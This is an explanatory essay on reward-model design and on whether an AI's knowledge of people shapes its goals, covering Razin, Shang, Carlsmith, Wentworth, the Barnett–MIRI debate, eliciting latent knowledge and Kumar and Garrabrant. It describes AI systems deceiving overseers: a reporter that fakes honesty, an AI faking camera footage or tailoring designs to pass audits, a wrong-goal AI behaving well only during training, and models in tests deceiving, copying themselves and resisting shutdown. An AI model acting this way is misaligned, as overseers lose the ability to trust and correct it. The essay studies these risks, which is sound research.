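### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

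Razin and colleagues explain part of the paradox by the size of the gaps between scores, which ranking accuracy ignores. Suppose a language model can adjust the probability of each answer separately. Leaving out the penalty for drift, policy gradient pushes an answer y up or down with a force of

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big),$$

where π(y) is the probability that the language model gives that answer, r(y) is the answer's score, and r̄ is the average score of the language model's answers. An answer therefore gains ground quickly only if the language model already gives it fairly often and it scores well above average.

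Suppose a language model answers a question wrongly 60% of the time, vaguely 30% of the time and clearly 10% of the time, and developers can train it with either of two reward models:

| Answer | Probability | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 60% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Vague | 30% | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Clear | 10% | 0.52 | 0.90 |

Model A ranks all three pairs correctly. Model B gets one wrong, scoring the wrong answer above the vague one. But the clear answer scores 0.66 above average with model B and only 0.015 above with model A, so model B initially pushes the language model towards that answer 44 times as hard.

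Reward variance measures this spread. It is the average squared distance between an answer's score and the mean score, over the answers that the language model is likely to give. In the example, it is 0.05 for model B and 0.000045 for model A. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3},$$

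so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes the minimum time ten times as long. Low variance makes the initial push weak, and they show that it also prevents the push from growing quickly.

Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to improve a language model, even when an almost completely inaccurate one would improve the same language model quickly. The inaccurate one only needs to score one good answer much higher than everything else, and can rank nearly all the other answers wrongly. They stress that this doesn't make accuracy harmful. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models improve the language model quickly and others slowly.

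Multiplying all of model A's scores by 40 may not solve the problem, because training estimates the push from a sample of answers, and larger scores magnify the random error in that estimate along with the push itself. Rescaling did not change the pattern in Razin and colleagues' preliminary experiments.

For their main experiment, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with six reward models. Human judgements are expensive, so they let another reward model, ArmoRM, define the true reward. Five of the six learned from ArmoRM's preferences, using different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers from a public dataset. To make the last one, the researchers took ArmoRM and shrank its scores to a thousandth on half the prompts, which kept every ranking correct but left almost no gaps on those prompts. They then put all the reward models on a common scale. The table shows three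 of the mixtures and both versions of ArmoRM:

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned from the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with shrunken scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

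The version with shrunken scores improved Pythia significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. Early in training, a learned reward model raised the true reward faster than ArmoRM, the model that defined the true reward.

After one round of training, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own answers. A combination of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, at 0.94. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a smaller Pythia, the correlation for variance alone was only 0.41, but the combination still reached 0.89. These figures come from only six reward models, and the negative correlation is partly due to the researchers including a perfectly accurate model with artificially low variance. The experiment shows that an accurate reward model doesn't guarantee fast training, but not how often developers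 encounter accurate models that lead to slow training.

### The best teacher depends on the language model

Reward variance depends on which answers a language model is likely to give, so the same reward model can work well for training one language model and not another. Suppose one reward model gives high scores only to answers with a worked example, and another only to answers with a diagram. A language model that sometimes gives examples but almost never draws diagrams will learn quickly from the first reward model and barely at all from the second. Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

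They also trained several language models with four public reward models, whose scores on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that worked best varied from one language model to another, and it wasn't always the most accurate one. High variance wasn't enough either. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest benchmark score and the highest variance. Training with it produced the largest rise in the scores it gave, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much.

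Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, ran a larger comparison, with 13 reward models and four language models. ArmoRM again defined the true reward. The table shows how four of the reward models ranked as teachers, from 1 (best) to 13 (worst), with their accuracy on the training prompts:

| Reward model | Accuracy | Llama 3B | Llama 1B | OLMo 1B | Qwen 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
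| OffsetBias | 86.4% | 6 | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| GRM | 85.0% | 1 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| InternLM2 | 82.8% | 13 | 13 | 1 | 13 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 77.8% | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |

OffsetBias was the most accurate of the 13 preference models, but it never ranked higher than sixth when used to train a language model. RM-Gemma-2B was the least accurate but ranked second or third with three of the four language models. Training with InternLM2 produced the best result for OLMo and the worst for the other three, two of which ended up worse than before training.

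Malik and colleagues found in their tests that such differences depended partly on whether the reward model and the language model came from the same family of models. A benchmark that gives each reward model a single score can't take this into account.

### Errors that speed up learning

Some mistakes in a reward model can help a language model learn. Suppose a language model gives an excellent answer 2% of the time, a passable one 50% of the time and a bad one 48% of the time. If the true rewards for these answers are 1, 0.8 and −1, as in a simulation by Shang and colleagues, the average reward is −0.06.

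If the reward model scores all three answers correctly, the push towards the passable answer is 0.43 and the push towards the excellent one is only 0.02, because the language model gives the passable answer much more often. Soon it gives the passable answer almost every time, and the average score approaches 0.8. The excellent answer is then only 0.2 above average and rarer than it was at the start, so the language model almost stops improving.

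Now suppose the reward model mistakenly gives the passable answer a score of −1. Only the excellent answer then scores above average, so training makes only that answer more likely. By a rough calculation, the language model gives the excellent answer 90% of the time after about 23 units of training time, compared with about 4,000 if the scores are correct.

| Training time | Average true reward with correct scores | Average true reward if the passable answer scores −1 |
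|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| 10 | 0.74 | −0.04 |
| 25 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The error helps only at intermediate lengths of training. If training stops very early, the error makes the result much worse. It doesn't improve the final result, because the excellent answer has the highest score with or without it. Intermediate lengths can still matter in practice, since developers usually train for only a few rounds.

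Shang and colleagues prove that correct scores can cause an arbitrarily long delay if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start. If its initial probability is q, they show that the time is at least on the order of q^(−14/13) with correct scores and at most on the order of q^(−1) with the error. For an answer that starts with a one-in-a-million chance, the first bound is only about 3 times the second, ignoring constants. The proof therefore guarantees a long delay but only a modest ratio between the two times, though the ratio can be far larger, as it is in the example.

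This result also complicates the advice to look for high reward variance. In the example, the variance starts at 0.82 with correct scores and 0.08 with the error. The problem with correct scores comes later, when the language model gives the passable answer nearly every time and the variance drops sharply.

Shang and colleagues classify a preference model's errors as harmful, benign or beneficial by their effect on learning. Giving a bad answer the top score is harmful because it leads to over-optimisation. Giving it a middling score can also do harm if the language model often gives that answer, because training may get stuck there. An error is usually benign if the answer's score is below average anyway, or if the language model almost never gives that answer. Underrating a mediocre answer can be beneficial if the language model gives it more often than the best one.

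The proofs use a very simple model of a language model, called a linear softmax policy. It answers a single prompt by choosing from a fixed list. Each answer y has a list of features φ(y), training adjusts a list of weights θ, and

$$\pi(y)=\frac{e^{\phi(y)\cdot\theta}}{\sum_z e^{\phi(z)\cdot\theta}}.$$

The main theorem assumes that training takes tiny steps in the exact direction of improvement. It also assumes that the answers have no features in common, so that learning to give one answer teaches the model nothing about another. This is unrealistic for most writing, since a passable essay and an excellent one have a lot in common. Shang and colleagues show that when good and mediocre answers share features, rewarding the mediocre answer doesn't necessarily hinder learning. If the two are extremely similar, the language model may need that reward to reach the best answer. If their features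 conflict, rewarding the mediocre answer hinders learning even more than when they have no features in common.

The researchers tested the idea on real language models in a task with clear rules, where Qwen3-1.7B had to follow two instructions about its response, such as starting it with a verb. They gave the model either half a point for each instruction it followed or a full point only if it followed both. When one instruction was noticeably easier, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while all-or-nothing scoring could teach it both. But all-or-nothing scoring succeeded in only about half the runs, and in the rest the model learned neither instruction. Withholding reward for mediocre responses therefore helps only if the model produces enough excellent ones to learn from.

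None of this contradicts Good's theorem, because more accurate knowledge of people's preferences is still an advantage as long as the developer doesn't have to use it directly as the training score. A developer who knows the true rewards can deliberately give the passable answer a low score, whereas one with an inaccurate reward model has to hope that its errors happen to have the same effect. To choose better scores, the developer also needs to know which answers the language model is likely to give.

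### Predicting which reward model will teach well

Shang and colleagues used their theory to design a measure they call harm-aware ranking accuracy. It doesn't count a misranking if the answers that people rejected all score below the language model's average score. Suppose the average is 0.5, and a reward model gives the preferred answer 0.1 and the rejected one 0.3. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but the new measure doesn't, because training would discourage the rejected answer anyway.

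Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually missed less of the possible gain. But its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving more weight to answers the language model was likely to write did not consistently help.

The measures did much worse when the researchers calculated them on RewardBench 2 instead of the prompts used in training. The reward model with the highest ordinary accuracy on that benchmark (73.9%) ranked tenth or lower as a teacher for all four language models. Shang and colleagues suggest that measures based on rankings may not be able to predict results well because rankings contain too little information about the true reward. At present, a developer choosing between reward models has no reliable substitute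 for training with each of them.

Accuracy better predicts a reward model's usefulness when the model only has to choose from finished answers. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, as in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Only the order of the scores matters, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal here. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench 2 strongly predict performance in best-of-N sampling.

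### Score differences that mean nothing

Even if larger gaps between scores speed up learning, they may not reflect real differences in quality. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* that variance in scores helps when it separates better answers from worse ones. They call a reward model oversensitive if it gives different scores to equally good answers, and argue that this variance is harmful.

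In one of their examples, the question is to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, are both correct. A leading reward model, Skywork V1, gave Djokovic −1.3, Farah −19.3, and Jack Sock, who didn't win, −18.8. A language model trained on these scores would learn to prefer Djokovic to Farah for no good reason, and to prefer Sock, a wrong answer, to Farah.

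Even a reward model that never ranks a worse answer above a better one can be oversensitive, giving different scores to equally good answers. On a set of questions with several correct answers, four popular reward models scored a correct answer clearly above an incorrect one in 93% to 99% of pairs. But when two answers were equally good, the models gave them roughly equal scores only 35% to 45% of the time.

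The proposed remedy is to make the scores coarser. To estimate how uncertain each score is, the method scores each answer four times while randomly switching off 2% of the reward model's network. It then groups answers whose scores are probably close enough to count as ties, and gives every answer in a group the same reward. For a reward model called GRM, this raised the share of equally good pairs treated as equal from 41% to 79%, but lowered the share of unequal pairs separated correctly from 97% to 83%.

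To test whether this trade was worthwhile, the researchers built a reward model with a known flaw. In 80% of its training comparisons, only the preferred answer followed instructions correctly. In the other 20%, the answers were equally correct, and the preferred one contained more hedging words such as "possibly". A language model trained on the raw scores got better at following instructions at first, then worse as it learned to hedge. It answered one riddle with "I am a casino possibly a nightclub but likely a casino." Coarser scores limited the hedging and preserved more of the gain in correctness.

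They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four existing reward models. Coarser scores gave better results by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and significantly worse results in none. However, each result came from only three runs, so the comparisons could miss even a large drop. With the reward model Skywork V2, the average on a mathematics test fell from 51.6 to 33.4 after one run failed, but the results varied too much for this drop to count as significant. All these experiments used one language model and one training algorithm, and Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that coarser scores could slow learning.

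### When training continues

The longer training lasts, the more it matters which answer the reward model scores highest. A reward model can be very accurate overall and still score the wrong answer highest. Suppose it ranks 1,000 possible answers perfectly, except that it puts the worst one at the top. It orders 99.8% of pairs correctly, but with enough training and no penalty for drifting from its original behavior, the language model would give the worst answer nearly every time. The error might do no harm in a short training run if the language model rarely gives that answer at first.

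In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the advantage of the less accurate reward models was temporary. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner with these models than with ArmoRM, and it could then fall. With accurate reward models, the language model also typically drifted less from its original state to reach a given true reward, which matters to developers who want to preserve its other abilities.

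*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a stronger reward model helped in practice. The researchers trained the same language model with reward models of several sizes. With the smallest, which had 7 billion parameters, the language model tended to raise its scores by writing longer answers. With the largest, which had 72 billion, answer length was much more stable. That version of the language model also did best on a chat benchmark that corrects for style, and scored about 3% higher on a mathematics competition than the version trained with the smallest. The reward models' benchmark accuracy was related to their quality overall, but their resistance to over-optimisation mattered more for the results.

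Even a reward model that made no errors would protect only against departures from the preferences in its training comparisons. If annotators preferred flattering answers to honest ones, an error that made the model underrate flattery could benefit users, no matter how long training continued.

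## Whether understanding human preferences makes an AI adopt them

The arguments so far concern how a better model of humans would affect an AI whose goal is already fixed. But developers train modern AIs by rewarding behaviour, not by installing a goal directly, and several goals can produce the same behaviour. A chatbot that gives honest, considerate answers during training might be pursuing its users' actual preferences, their approval, or something else that leads to the same answers. What the AI knows about people could affect which of these goals it ends up with.

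### Concepts that training can use

Language models learn to predict vast amounts of human writing before developers train them to behave well. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith points out that the models therefore need concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early. He accepts that a system can have these concepts without being motivated by them, but he thinks that having them so early makes them more likely to shape what the AI is later trained to pursue.

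He contrasts this with natural selection, which favoured people who passed on their genes but couldn't make passing on genes their goal, because until recently nobody had the concept. Selection gave them desires for things like food and sex instead. Developers who want an honest AI are better placed, since the AI already represents honesty when they start rewarding it.

Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, develops a similar argument in more detail and estimates its probability. He starts with a simulation that tracks every molecule in a group of people. It predicts everything they do, so it contains their values in the same sense that their bodies do. Yet no single part of it corresponds to "what these people value", and specifying which patterns of molecules do would be very hard. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has a representation of human values that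 training could target.

A simulation of every molecule in a forest need not contain a simple signal for trees, but real neural networks often do have one, such as the activity of one neuron. Wentworth's explanation is that a real network can't track every molecule, so it keeps only the information that matters at a distance. He calls a concept that summarises such information a natural abstraction. He thinks "human" is a natural abstraction, like "tree", and that it includes information about people's values, just as "tree" includes information about branching patterns. He gives a 70% chance that networks trained to predict will have a simple representation of human values.

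Developers then train the network on human feedback, which is only a proxy for those values. If the network already has a signal for what people value, using it is an easy way to predict the feedback, and the network may come to pursue the values themselves. For this to work, the feedback has to be good enough to pick out human values from everything else the network represents, but poor enough that the network can't do better by working out how people produced the feedback. Wentworth isn't sure any feedback meets both conditions.

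He puts the chance of success at this stage at 10–20%, assuming the first stage worked. His argument for optimism dates from before chatbots became widespread, yet he puts the overall chance of success at only about 10%, and at half that in the long run. He most expects failure to come from developers trying many systems and keeping the ones that seem to do what people want, which selects for the appearance rather than the behavior.

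### What Barnett and his critics disagree about

Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4 should make people more hopeful about AI safety. He addressed Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had long warned that making advanced AI safe would be very hard.

Barnett agrees that they never expected advanced AI to misunderstand human values, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about them. His argument is about having an explicit function that people can use to judge how good any outcome is. An AI that merely understood human values might lie about them or say nothing. GPT-4 answers ethical questions sensibly and usually does what people mean, not just what they literally say. Barnett therefore expected a successor to judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary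 person, which he considers good enough.

Barnett thinks MIRI used to treat this as a hard problem. One of his main pieces of evidence is Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, about a machine that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks the machine to increase her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes all of human morality. Barnett also cites a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods a room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron. The first difficulty Soares named was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

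Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He argues that the complexity of human wishes matters because someone has to put all of it into the AI's preferences, and nobody has a reliable way to put anything there. He thinks getting it into the AI's predictions is much easier but isn't enough, and he compares progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. In 2024, he added a note to the essay about wishes saying it concerned what an AI would have to value, not what it could understand.

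Bensinger's answer was similar. He thinks the main problem is aiming a superintelligence at any chosen goal, and that choosing the right goal is a smaller additional step. In his view, an AI's skill with language doesn't help much with either. But he conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to understand language so well so early.

| | Barnett | Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger |
|---|---|---|
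| What MIRI originally said was hard | Specifying a function that judges outcomes as people do, and separately getting an AI to maximise it | Getting an AI to pursue a chosen goal, which is harder because human values are complex |
| What GPT-4 showed | The first of these is easier than MIRI thought | AI learned to predict people earlier than expected |
| The premise in dispute | A usable judge of outcomes is a substantial part of the solution | It leaves nearly all of the problem unsolved |

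The documents Barnett quotes give each side some support. MIRI wrote in its 2017 research agenda that writing out people's full intentions for a machine was implausible, if not impossible, even for simple tasks, and Soares had written that extracting preferences from a model of a person would be "no easy task". But MIRI also warned in the agenda that an AI smart enough to figure out the intended goals would still have to be built to pursue them. So MIRI seems to have thought that identifying what people want and getting an AI to pursue it were both hard, and Yudkowsky seems right that it had always kept the two problems separate.

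People often summarise MIRI's view with Bensinger's 2013 phrase "the genie knows but doesn't care". Barnett argues that people misread it. On his reading, the genie cares a great deal about the goal its programmers wrote, but not about what they meant. If they made a mistake in the goal, an AI that later becomes clever enough to see the mistake has no reason to fix it. This is a strong argument about an AI that receives its goal before it learns about people. Language models learn in the opposite order, which is why Carlsmith thinks that early concepts matter.

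One participant in the discussion summarised Barnett's position, with Barnett's approval, as the claim that a very short program can now point to human values by asking GPT what is good. A critic replied that a program could be just as short if it phoned a random stranger and asked the same question, and that nobody thinks this would solve the problem. Someone else objected to the comparison because a stranger would be slow and wouldn't know the context, whereas a language model could be built into the AI and use the AI's understanding of the situation.

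That would be better than a phone call, but the AI would still need a reason to act on the answers. If developers use the judge to reward the AI, the judge becomes a reward model, and the AI can learn to exploit its mistakes. Wentworth, who joined the discussion on the critics' side, thinks it would be disastrous to make a powerful AI maximise what people say about moral questions, which he distinguishes from human values.

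### Why training corrects beliefs more easily than goals

Another critic of Barnett explains why an AI might gain accurate knowledge without gaining the right goals. If an AI has false beliefs, its predictions fail, and the poor reasoning behind one mistake usually causes others. A wrong goal has no such effect. Suppose developers want an AI to fill the universe with diamonds, but it ends up wanting to calculate digits of pi. If it also believes that its developers will keep it running only if it makes diamonds, it will make them during training just as well as an AI with the right goal would. It can also be excellent at economics and astrophysics, since neither requires caring about diamonds.

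A defender of Barnett's position replied that developers decide what training penalises. If half the training examples test whether the AI behaves well, training will penalise bad behaviour as much as false beliefs. Feedback can also become more detailed as the AI improves. For example, an AI that has learned never to lie can then learn that lying to protect someone from a murderer is acceptable.

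This reply is convincing about behaviour that developers can observe. It doesn't address the AI that makes diamonds for the sake of pi, because that AI makes no mistakes for feedback to correct. It does raise the question of how likely training is to produce such an AI, and better knowledge of human preferences could affect that likelihood.

One of the commenters proposes a way to think about this. Suppose that training tends to find the simplest goal that fits the rewarded behaviour. What counts is how much information it takes to pick out each goal, given everything the AI already represents. If each extra bit of information makes a goal half as likely, then the odds of getting actual preferences instead of approval are

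$$\frac{\Pr(\text{preferences})}{\Pr(\text{approval})}=2^{-(K_{\text{pref}}-K_{\text{app}})},$$

where the two Ks are the numbers of bits needed to pick out each goal. Some invented numbers show what follows:

| What the AI knows | Bits for actual preferences | Bits for approval | Odds of preferences against approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 60 | 50 | 1 to 1,024 |
| More about everything | 30 | 20 | 1 to 1,024 |
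| More about everything, and especially about actual preferences | 22 | 20 | 1 to 4 |

In the second row, the AI understands human preferences far better, but it understands approval better too, so the odds don't change. This understanding helps only if it makes the right goal simpler relative to the wrong ones. The commenter worries most about how many wrong goals there are, since an AI with almost any long-term aim could behave well in training to pursue that aim later.

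It is uncertain whether neural networks acquire goals in anything like this way. If they do, Carlsmith's argument also requires that the concept of honesty an AI gets from pre-training be easier to use than the concept of what an evaluator would consider honest. Human writing contains plenty of material for learning both.

### Knowledge and conduct in current models

Chatbots can know what is good for someone and still do something else. *Wouldn't AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example. ChatGPT seems to understand that people with psychosis should sleep regularly and take their medication, yet it has encouraged some users' delusions and talked them out of taking their medication. The supplement compares this with people who study evolutionary biology and don't then rush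 to donate to sperm and egg banks.

Some of these conversations may have gone wrong because ChatGPT didn't recognise that the user was ill. That doesn't explain the behaviour of the therapy chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues, which could still give good advice but learned to withhold it from users who rewarded harmful advice. The comparison with biology students is less persuasive, because they learn about evolution long after it has shaped their desires, whereas an AI learns about honesty while developers can still change what it pursues.

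Carlsmith, who announced in the same essay that he would soon join Anthropic, draws more hope from current models. Fairly basic training on human feedback has made them behave well in many situations unlike those in their training. He complains that pessimists count each strange or harmful incident as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that it is easier.

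In tests, models have deceived people, tried to copy themselves elsewhere and resisted being shut down. Carlsmith says they mostly did so for reasons people can recognise, such as being helpful, avoiding harm or finishing their assigned task. This is some evidence that human concepts shape what models pursue. It is less reassuring about safety, because a model that deceives its developers to prevent harm has adopted one human value and neglected others.

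This evidence is hard to interpret, because we would expect good behaviour both from an AI that has adopted people's preferences and from one that is good at predicting what they will reward. Wentworth imagines a computer that simulates the whole physical world and uses the result to continue a text. It would answer moral questions at least as well as GPT-4, although nothing inside it corresponds to human values. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from answers alone, and that studies of how networks represent concepts internally are more relevant.

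Others in the discussion think that he and Yudkowsky separate prediction from motivation too sharply. A language model acts by producing text, so predicting a helpful answer and giving one are nearly the same. Children may also acquire some of their morals by learning to predict how other people will react. One commenter, who shares much of MIRI's outlook, accepts that current models care about people's preferences but doubts that they care robustly. This could be tested by checking whether they still behave well when they become more capable, pursue a goal for a long time, or face users who try to trick them.

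Carlsmith suspects that today's models have rather alien motivations underneath. He accepts that an AI which optimised the world extremely hard for slightly wrong values could leave nothing people would care about. But he thinks developers should aim for the easier goal of an AI that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to seize power. Image classifiers sometimes misjudge altered pictures that no person would, but they are still reliable enough to use. Similarly, an AI that had absorbed human values imperfectly might be safe enough for many purposes, as long as its errors didn't lead it to go rogue.

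### The diamond and the camera

Better knowledge of people can also make training go wrong. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people judge which predicted videos look good. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and then make the camera show a picture of it.

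The AI must have some information about the theft, since it has to account for the tampering to predict the video correctly. The researchers want to add a "reporter", a part of the AI that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer truthfully in complicated ones.

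Two different reporters would do perfectly on the simple cases. One, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, translates the predictor's internal representation into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, this reporter finds the diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault. The other, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

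| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | the diamond | yes | yes |
| A clumsy thief takes the diamond | an empty pedestal | no | no |
| A thief takes the diamond and fakes the video | the diamond | no | yes |

If training contains only cases like the first two, both reporters get the same score. In the third case, the human simulator gives the answer the owners would have believed anyway. If an AI then searched for actions that make this reporter answer yes, faking the video would score as well as protecting the diamond.

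Christiano and colleagues are looking for training methods that work even in the worst case. They don't claim that training would usually produce a human simulator, and they find it plausible that the most natural way for the reporter to answer is to translate information the predictor already has. But a human simulator needs a model of how people interpret what they see, so the better the AI's existing model of people, the less the reporter has to learn to simulate them.

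Evaluators' mistakes make this worse. Suppose they label 1,000 cases and get 50 wrong. If the errors are random, neither reporter can predict them, and both match about 950 labels. If all 50 errors come from falling for the same kind of fake, a human simulator can match all 1,000 labels, while an honest reporter still matches only 950. As an AI's model of people improves, errors that used to look random become predictable, and training rewards the human simulator for reproducing them.

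Even a few predictable errors could outweigh a large initial advantage for honesty. Suppose that honest translation starts out a million times as likely as human simulation, and that each reporter gives 99% probability to its own answer. Each predictable error then favours the human simulator by 99 to 1, so after four errors, human simulation is about 96 times as likely as honest translation. Real training doesn't weigh the alternatives this exactly.

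Wentworth's hope and this worry depend on much the same facts about training. He wants feedback noisy enough that the AI can't work out how people produced it and relies on their values instead. Random noise would help, but a more accurate model of the people giving the feedback would make their process easier to work out.

### Attempts to favour the honest reporter

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, offered prizes for better training methods. It received 197 proposals, and its *ELK prize results* describes how the main ones could fail.

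Several proposals for detecting a human simulator relied on its resemblance to a system that predicts human behaviour. But a human simulator's calculations could be disguised so that they were hard to use for predicting people, and the simulator might still be simpler than an honest reporter. Other proposals rewarded reporters whose answers depended on what was actually happening, not just on the video. A dishonest reporter could meet that requirement by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video.

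Other proposals would compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it, removing whatever reveals what a person will believe. The Alignment Research Center found these proposals harder to defeat, but its counterexample is a compressor that simulates a person, keeps only the distinctions that person would draw, and copies their errors. The Center doubted that such a compressor would always be computationally feasible, and expected that in practice the best compressor would translate the predictor's state faithfully in some places and imitate people in others.

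It treated one conceivable failure as enough to reject a proposal, so a method that failed this test might still work on real systems.

### Withholding information about the evaluators

If a human simulator works by reusing a human model, developers could try to keep the AI from learning about people. It would then have no human model to reuse, so honest answers might be easier for it to learn. Christiano (2021) considers this idea in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* and mostly rejects it, though he acknowledges that it would defeat the particular arguments he had given for expecting dishonest answers.

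His first objection is that information leaks. An AI that sees things people have made can infer something about how they think and which concepts come naturally to them. Moderate leakage might be harmless, but it might also produce a reporter that is honest in some cases and tells people what they expect to hear in others.

An AI could also use its training questions to learn how people interpret observations, even if developers had removed every other trace of human psychology. To learn to answer questions about the diamond in human terms, it needs examples of people's questions and the correct answers, and these contain a lot of information about how people picture the world.

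Christiano also distrusts any method whose safety depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from an AI that is getting better at working things out. He prefers a method that works even if the AI understands both people and its own training. He has more hope for training that involves additional AI systems, which could keep the process too complex for the AI to predict as it becomes more capable. He compares this to protecting a message with a secret key instead of relying on the encryption method staying secret.

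The discussion below his post considers training an AI to forget facts about people. A second system would try to extract those facts from the first, and developers would train the first until the second failed. But the second system must not already know the facts, or its success wouldn't show that the first still knew them. It also needs enough time and computing power to find facts that the first system has merely hidden, and with those resources it might learn about people by itself.

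Withholding information about how people think and judge is least practical for chatbots, because the text they learn language from is full of it. Withholding it would also remove the concepts on which Carlsmith and Wentworth base their hopes. Developers could instead let the AI learn what people value but not how its particular evaluators check answers or what mistakes they make. That resembles Gorman and Armstrong's advice to let an AI learn preferences before biases, and it has the same weakness, since the AI could infer the evaluators' mistakes from their labels. An AI that guards a vault needs to know much less about people than a chatbot, so developers could withhold more from it, but they would still have to teach it what its owners mean by "safe".

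## Whether an AI should model people when its task does not require it

An AI that predicts the shapes of proteins needs to know even less about people than one that guards a vault. Human preferences don't affect how a protein folds, and a laboratory can check the AI's answers. Under the premises of Good's theorem, a model of human preferences that took no resources to build or use wouldn't make such an AI expect to do worse at its task, but it probably wouldn't help much either. Whether the AI should have one then depends on the model's possible effects beyond the task.

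Kumar and Garrabrant argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that many of those other effects are bad. They want safety researchers to work more on AI designs that don't use human models. They don't consider their arguments decisive, and they list the main difficulties.

### Checking the work of a system that knows its judges

Kumar and Garrabrant's leading example is an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. The developers aren't sure the AI is safe, so they first run it on data about invented cities, some of them outlandish. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant think that how far the developers should trust these designs depends on whether the AI has a model of human judgement.

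Suppose the AI finds a good design 60% of the time, and its auditors approve 90% of good designs and 5% of bad ones. If the AI knows about transport but not about the auditors, its design is both good and approved 54% of the time, and both bad and approved 2% of the time. Now suppose the AI knows no more about transport but can also predict the auditors' verdicts, and submits only designs that will pass.

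| | AI that can't predict the auditors | AI that submits only what will pass |
|---|---|---|
| Designs that are good | 60% | 60% |
| Designs the auditors approve | 56% | 100% |
| Approved designs that are good | 96% | 60% |

The second AI's designs are no worse on average, but the auditors now approve all of them, so they can no longer catch the bad ones. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past papers instead of the subject, so that a higher score is weaker evidence of what the student knows.

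An AI that knew and respected all of people's preferences wouldn't fool them about a design, because they prefer not to be fooled. But if the city counted on an even better model to solve the problem, it would be relying on the AI to have learned that preference correctly, which is the kind of thing the audit was supposed to check.

Leaving out the human model doesn't fully prevent designs that fool people, because developers usually fix a system that fails an audit and try again. If a faulty system never produces a good design, and each new version has a 5% chance of getting a bad one approved, the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is 64%. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this a weaker pressure towards such designs than a model of the auditors would create, since an AI can consult its model far more often than developers repeat the audit.

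The argument is strong only to the extent that developers rely on human judgement to check the AI's work. A program can verify a formal proof line by line, so an AI couldn't get an invalid proof accepted however much it knew about mathematicians. For such tasks, keeping the AI ignorant of people adds little to the audit. It would add more for transit design, where people have to judge the result, but an AI designing a transit system can hardly avoid learning about people, because it has to know where they want to go.

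### When the sign is wrong

Developers may also make ordinary programming mistakes. Kumar and Garrabrant give the toy example of an AI whose objective has the wrong sign. They expect a faulty AI's behaviour to depend on what it knows, though not in the way its developers intended, so they would prefer it to know little about human preferences. If a mistake made an AI pursue some goal without limit, they would rather the goal were solving puzzles than something closely connected to what people want.

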